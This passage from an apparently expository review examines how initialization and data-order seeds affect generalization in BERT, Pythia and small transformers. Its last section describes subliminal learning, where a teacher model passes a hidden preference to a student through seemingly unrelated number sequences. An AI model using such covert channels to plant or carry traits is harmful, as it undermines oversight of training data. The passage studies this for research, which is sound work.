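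The first four rows show the pattern expected around a near tie. The data favour the hierarchical rule at one end and the linear rule at the other, and the outcome depends on the seed in between. The last row shows that a model can fit the questions without learning either rule. Qin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since even 1% of centre-embedded sentences was enough for models to learn the linear rule consistently.

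The split at 10% is clear only among stable runs. To measure stability, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute changes in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{Acc}_i - \mathrm{Acc}_{i-1}\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of tests. Across the five mixes in the table that contain some centre-embedded sentences or none, commitment to a rule was not automatic, but in the mixes used for this analysis the stable runs ended close to 0% or 100%. Many other runs still had large swings in accuracy long after they had mastered the training questions. For an unstable run, the final score depends partly on the step at which training stops.

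Qin and colleagues plotted 30 runs on the original version of the dataset. Once the training error had levelled off, every run scored 0% on the test questions, so all of them had first learned the linear rule. Some later began to move toward the hierarchical rule, at different times and with many reversals. Which rule removed most of the training error first cannot explain these differences, because it was the linear rule in every run. The seeds must have influenced whether and when a model moved away from the linear rule.

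In another experiment, where all copied statements were centre-embedded, varying the number of sentence structures had a similar effect to varying the mix. With few structures, training was fairly stable, but the models memorized them and did not apply the hierarchical rule to new ones. With many structures, most models learned the rule. Training was least stable in between. Seeds can therefore matter near a boundary between memorizing and learning a rule, as well as near one between two rules.

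Initialization and data order changed together in all these runs, so the results do not show how much each contributed. The same is true of the 79 question-forming models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which also used dropout, another source of randomness.

### Distributions over many seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds per mix and twice as many training steps. When the centre-embedded share of the copied statements reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Individual models fell into two groups, one at 0% and one at 80% to 100%, with few in between. The mix changed the proportion of models in each group.

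Both groups remained even when 100% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, so the mix alone did not determine how close the rules were to a tie. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even this training set may have lacked variety. Alternatively, the linear rule may be easier to learn, which could partly offset the influence of the statements. In either case, even the most one-sided mix left the rules close enough to a tie for the seeds to matter.

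Larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they applied still depended on the seed. When 90% of the statements were centre-embedded, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU data, some runs still failed and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, all runs scored around or above that level. A model three times as large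 succeeded consistently with 10% MMLU data.

This is the clearest example of seeds that matter only in a narrow zone. However, it concerns whether a model relearns a skill, not which of two equally accurate rules it learns, so it is more like the failed BERT runs. The groups also appeared in the models' loss, a continuous measure, so they were not produced by scoring answers as right or wrong. But the loss on the training text formed a single smooth distribution.

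A model can also fail to learn a capability with any seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to count from one number to another and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. One-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, although they were almost perfect at the training lengths. In an addition task with 200 seeds per model size, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, and then became gradually more common with size. Zhao and colleagues again did not report separate results for initialization and data order.

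### Fine-tuned models in separate valleys

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned their 100 copies of BERT on data that the two rules did not fit exactly equally well, because a few training examples contradict the word-overlap rule. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined whether copies with different heuristics had ended in different valleys of the loss landscape. They mixed the weights of two models, as in the barrier experiments described earlier, but measured the largest loss barrier on any part of the line between the models instead of the barrier along the whole line. This measure, which they call the convexity gap, also detects a hump on a path where the loss otherwise dips below its values at the end points.

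Grouping the models by this distance produced two clusters, even though it used only ordinary MNLI data:

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 88 | 12 |
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs that contradict word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of that accuracy (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

Models in the smaller cluster treated sentences largely as unordered sets of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax, but tended to use a different shortcut, predicting that a sentence entails any complete phrase or clause within it. Neither group had learned to solve the task in general.

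Cluster membership explains about 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy, as calculated from the table. Most of the variation is between models in the larger cluster, so the seeds affected more than which of the two valleys a model ended up in. The smaller cluster also scored half a point lower on MNLI itself. Exceptions to the word-overlap rule are too rare in MNLI to account for more than a tenth of a point, so the smaller cluster must have been slightly worse in other ways too.

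Juneja and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which models judged whether two questions meant the same thing. During fine-tuning, models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of a cluster moved further in. A large enough early difference can therefore become permanent. However, the valleys are separate only along straight lines, since for MNLI Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two clusters along which the loss stayed almost constant.

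Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the networks the difference lies. They compared the ten BERT copies that did best on these HANS pairs with the ten that did worst, and joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another. Joining copies at an early layer hardly reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joining a good copy to a bad one in the last quarter of the network reduced it considerably, but joining two copies from the same group there did not. The copies therefore seem to share most of their lower-level features and differ in how the last layers use them.

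This location would fit an influence of the random output layer, whose weights send the first gradients into the layers just below it. But data order could also have its largest effect there, and both seeds changed from copy to copy. Two other results from Juneja and colleagues bear on the separate roles of the seeds:

- When they trained the output layer first and the rest of the model afterwards, the clusters largely disappeared. This is what one would expect if the layer's random starting weights had helped to create the clusters, but the smaller gradients in the second stage could have the same effect.
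- On CoLA, the grammar task, 48 runs shared the same initial output layer and differed only in data order. One of them ended outside the valley that contained the others, and it did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources. Data order alone can apparently lead to a different valley, but one case gives little idea of how often.

### What counts as a tie

These experiments support the claim that seeds matter most when two rules are nearly tied, but only if "tied" means that the rules are equally easy to learn and fit the data equally well. The counting and nesting rules always fit the training strings equally well, but one-layer networks with weight decay learned only the counting rule. Similarly, models trained with 99% right-branching statements learned only the linear rule, even though the linear and hierarchical rules always fit the questions equally well.

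In terms of the growth model, let $m$ be the average lead of rule 1 when the outcome is decided, including any advantage from being easier to learn. Let $s$ be the standard deviation that the two seeds together add to this lead. If their combined contribution is normal and the rule with the lead wins completely, the share of runs that learn rule 1 is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right).$$

Both rules appear in at least 5% of runs as long as $m$ is within $1.64\,s$ of zero. The more strongly the seeds affect the lead, the further the rules can be from a tie and still both appear this often. In the question experiment, a wide range of mixes produced two groups, which suggests that the effect of the seeds was large compared with that of the statements.

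If a fraction $p$ of runs learn one rule and the rest learn the other, two randomly chosen runs learn different rules with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = ½$. The claim that runs differ most often when two rules are tied is therefore true by definition if "tied" means that half of the runs learned each rule. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of how easy each rule is to learn, such as the number of steps a network takes to learn it from data that only that rule fits. None of these experiments used such a measure to predict how many runs would learn each rule.

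The distance from a tie also affects how much of the variation comes from each seed. The table is based on the assumption that initialization and data order contribute equally to the lead and that their contributions add up.

| Runs that learn the more common rule | Two random runs learn different rules | Three runs that share one seed include both rules | Main effect of each seed | Interaction |
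|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 98% | 4% | 5% | 15% | 70% |

When one rule wins more often than the other, the seeds change the outcome less often, and more of the remaining variation comes from the interaction between them. The less common rule then usually wins only if both seeds favour it. In the last row, if one pairing of an initialization and a data order produces the rare rule, the same order has only about a one in six chance of producing it again with a new initialization. The unusual CoLA run, one of 48, may be such a case. Starting from the one initialization that Juneja and colleagues used, its data order led to a different valley, but it might well not do so from another initialization.

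## When the starting point is itself a pretrained model

In each BERT experiment described so far, all copies started from the same pretrained weights. A different pretraining run would have changed all the starting weights except those in the new output layer, so for fine-tuning, the pretraining seed works like an initialization seed for almost the whole network.

Its influence on features can easily exceed that of the random output layer. In the earlier calculation for BERT, a feature's head start depends partly on how strongly the pretrained layers express it. If they express feature 1 more strongly than feature 2 by 10%, the log head start is $2\ln 1.1$, or 0.19. In the example with well-expressed features, the random output layer contributed 0.08.

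### Early evidence from BERT

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under other conditions. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2022) released *The MultiBERTs*, 25 versions of BERT-base pretrained with different random seeds. Researchers can fine-tune each version several times to separate variation between pretrained models from variation between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

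In early studies, changing BERT's pretraining seed affected its answers on ordinary tasks less than changing its fine-tuning seed did, but measures of bias did shift with the pretraining seed, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Yang and Park note that these studies did not isolate the cause.

### Models that learn a map of cities

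To look for the cause, Yang and Park built a small artificial world in which they knew what a good internal representation would be. It contains 5,175 cities, each with two coordinates. The training data consists of statements from seven geometric tasks, such as `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`, and never includes the coordinates themselves. To predict these statements well, a model has to infer where the cities are. Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer transformers for 656,000 steps each, changing only the seeds for initialization and data order.

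They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, which was to give the signed angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. An answer within 10° counted as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test combined cities from both groups, so a model needed a single map that placed both groups consistently.

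A model that always gives the most common angle scores 0.10 on this test. Models whose pretraining data never related the two groups reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

The final pretraining losses of the 278 models fell within a 5% band, but their test scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of these models, 216 scored 0.205 or lower, and only 15 scored 0.30 or higher. Yet the median accuracy on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning was 0.89, so most models had learned the task in a way that did not generalize to mixed groups.

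Pretraining loss explained 17% of the variance in test scores and was of little use for picking a model, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss scored at least 0.30. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 models from the point where each first reached the same held-out loss, for half the usual time. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the final checkpoints. The differences had therefore arisen well before pretraining ended, and the rest of pretraining mostly preserved them.

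### How much the fine-tuning order adds

The fine-tuning seed controlled only the data order in these experiments. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 orders each:

| Pretrained model | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Good | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Borderline | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
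| Borderline | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Borderline | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Poor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. This share is probably higher than it would be for a typical set of models, because Yang and Park chose the seven pretrained models to cover the whole range from poor to very good. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning orders each, the share was 73.6%. The other 26.4% combines the main effect of the fine-tuning order, its interaction with the pretrained model and any noise.

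Data order mattered most for the borderline models, as one would expect near a tie. Poor models may have varied less partly because their scores were already close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer. But the good model scored far above that level, and its scores still varied by only 0.04.

A borderline starting point could also explain why the 100 BERT copies differed so much on HANS. BERT may have represented sentence structure just well enough that some fine-tuning runs learned to use it and others did not. Repeating the experiment with many fine-tuning seeds on each of several MultiBERTs would test this.

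### Crossing initializations with pretraining orders

To separate the effects of initialization and data order in pretraining, Yang and Park took ten pretraining seeds of varying quality and combined each seed's initialization with each seed's data order. This required 90 pretraining runs beyond the original ten. They then fine-tuned every model in the usual way.

A seed's original score was a poor predictor of how well its initialization or data order would do in other combinations. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initialization with the nine other orders was −0.12, and the corresponding correlation for data orders was 0.02. The seed with the best original score averaged only 0.15 when its initialization was paired with other orders and 0.18 when its order was paired with other initializations. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the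 two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction in which a good model needs a particular pairing of initialization and order. The success rate of the new combinations fits that interpretation. Three of the ten original models had scored at least 0.30, because Yang and Park had deliberately included good ones. Only two of the 90 new combinations did as well, or about 2%, compared with 5% of all 278 models. Reusing initializations and orders from good runs therefore gave no better odds than new seeds would have.

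However, ten seeds are too few to rule out a moderate main effect. If initialization alone accounted for a fifth of the variance, and interaction and noise for the rest, the expected correlation would be about 0.37, which is within the 95% interval around −0.12 (−0.70 to 0.55). Comparing the row and column averages of the whole grid would be a more sensitive test than these correlations.

The grid also has only one run per cell, so there is no way to tell an interaction from noise, and small rounding differences can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps.

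Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with both seeds unchanged, using language models of one billion parameters. They measured how often each model refused each of 3,212 requests, and correlated these refusal rates between models:

| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different fine-tuning orders | 0.985 |
| The same initialization and data order, in separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
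| Only the pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating both pretraining seeds therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between using different seeds and sharing a pretraining run. In a smaller comparison, pairs that shared only the initialization and pairs that shared only the order each had a correlation of 0.822, against 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The fine-tuned models mainly inherited the outcome of one particular run, which the two seeds did not determine.

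The result may not hold for the much smaller city models, but repeating some of the 100 combinations would show how much of their variation comes from rounding.

### Copying a representation

Whatever made the pretrained models different, the difference that affects fine-tuning could be in their representations, the internal values a model computes for each city. Yang and Park first tested whether a good representation is sufficient. In a separate version of the experiment, they added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's internal values during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The test score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the score stayed at 0.17, so the models needed the correct map, not just a distinct label for each city.

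They then tried to transfer a learned representation from a very good model, the teacher, to two poor ones. Before fine-tuning, they trained each poor model on ordinary pretraining text to reduce

$$\|h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\|^2,$$

where $h_5$ stands for the internal values after the fifth layer, $x$ for the text and $\theta$ for the weights. They kept this term in the loss during fine-tuning.

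| Treatment | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions first | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the teacher's predictions made the poor models agree with it more often on the next token, but did not help them generalize. Using a model's own pretrained representation as the target did not help either, so the added term alone cannot explain the gain. Yang and Park also copied 274 representations into one poor model. The resulting scores correlated at 0.70 with the scores the teachers achieved when fine-tuned with a similar restriction on how fast their representations could change.

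This is strong evidence that the representation causes much of the difference between pretrained models. It does not show that a better starting point is enough, because the teacher continued to influence fine-tuning. When Yang and Park copied the representation first and then fine-tuned one of the models normally, its score reached 0.20 but fell back to 0.13.

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage an inherited representation. The pretrained models whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalize worst (correlation −0.40). A model that generalized poorly could still fit the fine-tuning examples by changing its representation. When Yang and Park limited how fast the representation could change, many of these poor models no longer learned even the in-distribution examples. Accuracy on those examples then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and correlated with the out-of-distribution score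 (0.67). A developer could therefore identify promising pretrained models without any out-of-distribution data.

### The same test in Pythia

Pythia is a family of openly available language models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine pretraining runs with new seeds to the original run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten models at each of the two largest sizes on facts about invented people, such as which city someone lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether the models could name the country where each of 160 people lived. The models had learned each person's city but had never seen the two facts combined for that person.

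Across pretraining seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million. These ranges come from one fine-tuning run per model, so they include some effect of the fine-tuning order.

Copying a representation from the tenth of 12 layers raised the weakest 160-million-parameter model from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when the target was the model's own representation. At the larger size, copying from a late layer raised two weak models from 0.28 and 0.37 to about 0.5. It beat the corresponding control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from earlier layers added little or nothing.

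One of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, near the bottom of the range. Yang and Park chose it because it did well when they restricted changes to its representation. A pretrained model can thus contain a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning does not exploit, so its score after one such run is an imperfect measure of what it learned in pretraining.

### Stable averages, different answers

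Van der Wal and colleagues emphasized how little the seed mattered. In their 50 runs, models of the same size had nearly the same average accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through similar phases of training. The only two clear outliers were models with 410 million parameters whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. Yang and Park's range at that size includes these two runs, so failed training could account for part of that range.

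But models with the same accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. It ended at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, that means agreement on only 62.5% of questions.

They also trained small classifiers to predict linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal values, and found that these classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. This is compatible with the findings on city maps. Yang and Park found that a similar measure, how accurately a linear formula recovers a city's coordinates, was almost unrelated to how well a model generalized after fine-tuning. Two models can contain the same amount of information, but one may arrange it in a way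 that suits a new task much better.

An average can also hide differences in rare cases. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, the models' predictions diverged even as each model's loss improved. Larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of frequent words converged, while those of rare words ended further apart than at initialization.

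The average is also more stable on some benchmarks than on others. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially on many benchmarks even when the models shared a data order and differed only in initialization. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to test the benefit of an extra training stage in a three-billion-parameter model. The gain on standard tests held up across seeds, but a smaller effect on the recall of exact text reversed with one of them.

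The results for the MultiBERTs and the city models may also conflict because of what the fine-tuning seed controls. For a BERT classifier, that seed also initializes the output layer, and some runs fail, so the pretraining seed accounts for less of the variation. The measures also differ, because the results for ordinary tasks come from counting disagreements on familiar kinds of input.

### A set of models with the wrong labels

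The Pythia release also includes 160-million-parameter variants that should separate the two pretraining seeds. Three have a new data order with the original initialization, and three supposedly have a new initialization with the original order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used them to estimate how far each training example moves a model toward its final weights. The kinds of text with the most influence changed in a similar way during every run, but they varied somewhat more between runs with different orders than between runs with different initializations. The paper therefore suggests that order may matter slightly more than initialization.

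The comparison cannot show this, because the three "initialization" variants all started training from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discovered the error while working on *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The files saved before training contain different random weights, but after the first step the weights are identical to those of the original Pythia model. Some rows of the embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each token, never receive a gradient from the data and only shrink during training. In the finished variants, these rows were scaled copies of the original model's rows, which confirms that training had continued from the replaced weights.

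The three variants differ because the optimizer's running averages apparently still included a first gradient computed from the discarded random weights. This small disturbance was enough that, by the end of training, the variants' weights were about as far from the original model's as those of the variants with a new data order.

Nishida and colleagues therefore compared a change of order with this disturbance, not with a change of initialization. They also had only three runs of each kind, and the difference came mainly from one run. The same error affects *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which tested these variants on sentences with a repeated name. At the low point of training, accuracy ranged from 27% to 36% across the three supposed initializations, although neither seed had changed.

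### What a shared initialization leaves behind

Tang and colleagues trained two new versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that do have different initializations, and used them to study subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. They fine-tuned a teacher model to prefer an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The table shows how often the student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

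| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared initialization improved transfer much more than a shared data order did. Tang and colleagues also repeated the original model's pretraining on different hardware, with both seeds unchanged. Transfer between these two runs was only about as strong as between models that shared an initialization but not a data order. Once rounding differences had separated the runs, the shared data order seemed to add little.

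This is compatible with the refusal experiment, in which a shared initialization made no detectable difference, because the two experiments measure different things. Subliminal learning depends on whether training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's preference, which is more likely if corresponding weights have similar roles in both models. Refusal rates depend only on behaviour, and models can behave alike or differently whether or not their weights correspond.

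A shared initialization also did not always help. In another model family, OLMo, pairs that shared only an initialization did no better than pairs that shared neither initialization nor training text. When Pythia students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, even pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage. A shared initialization can therefore have a lasting effect on the weights without making two models learn the same features.
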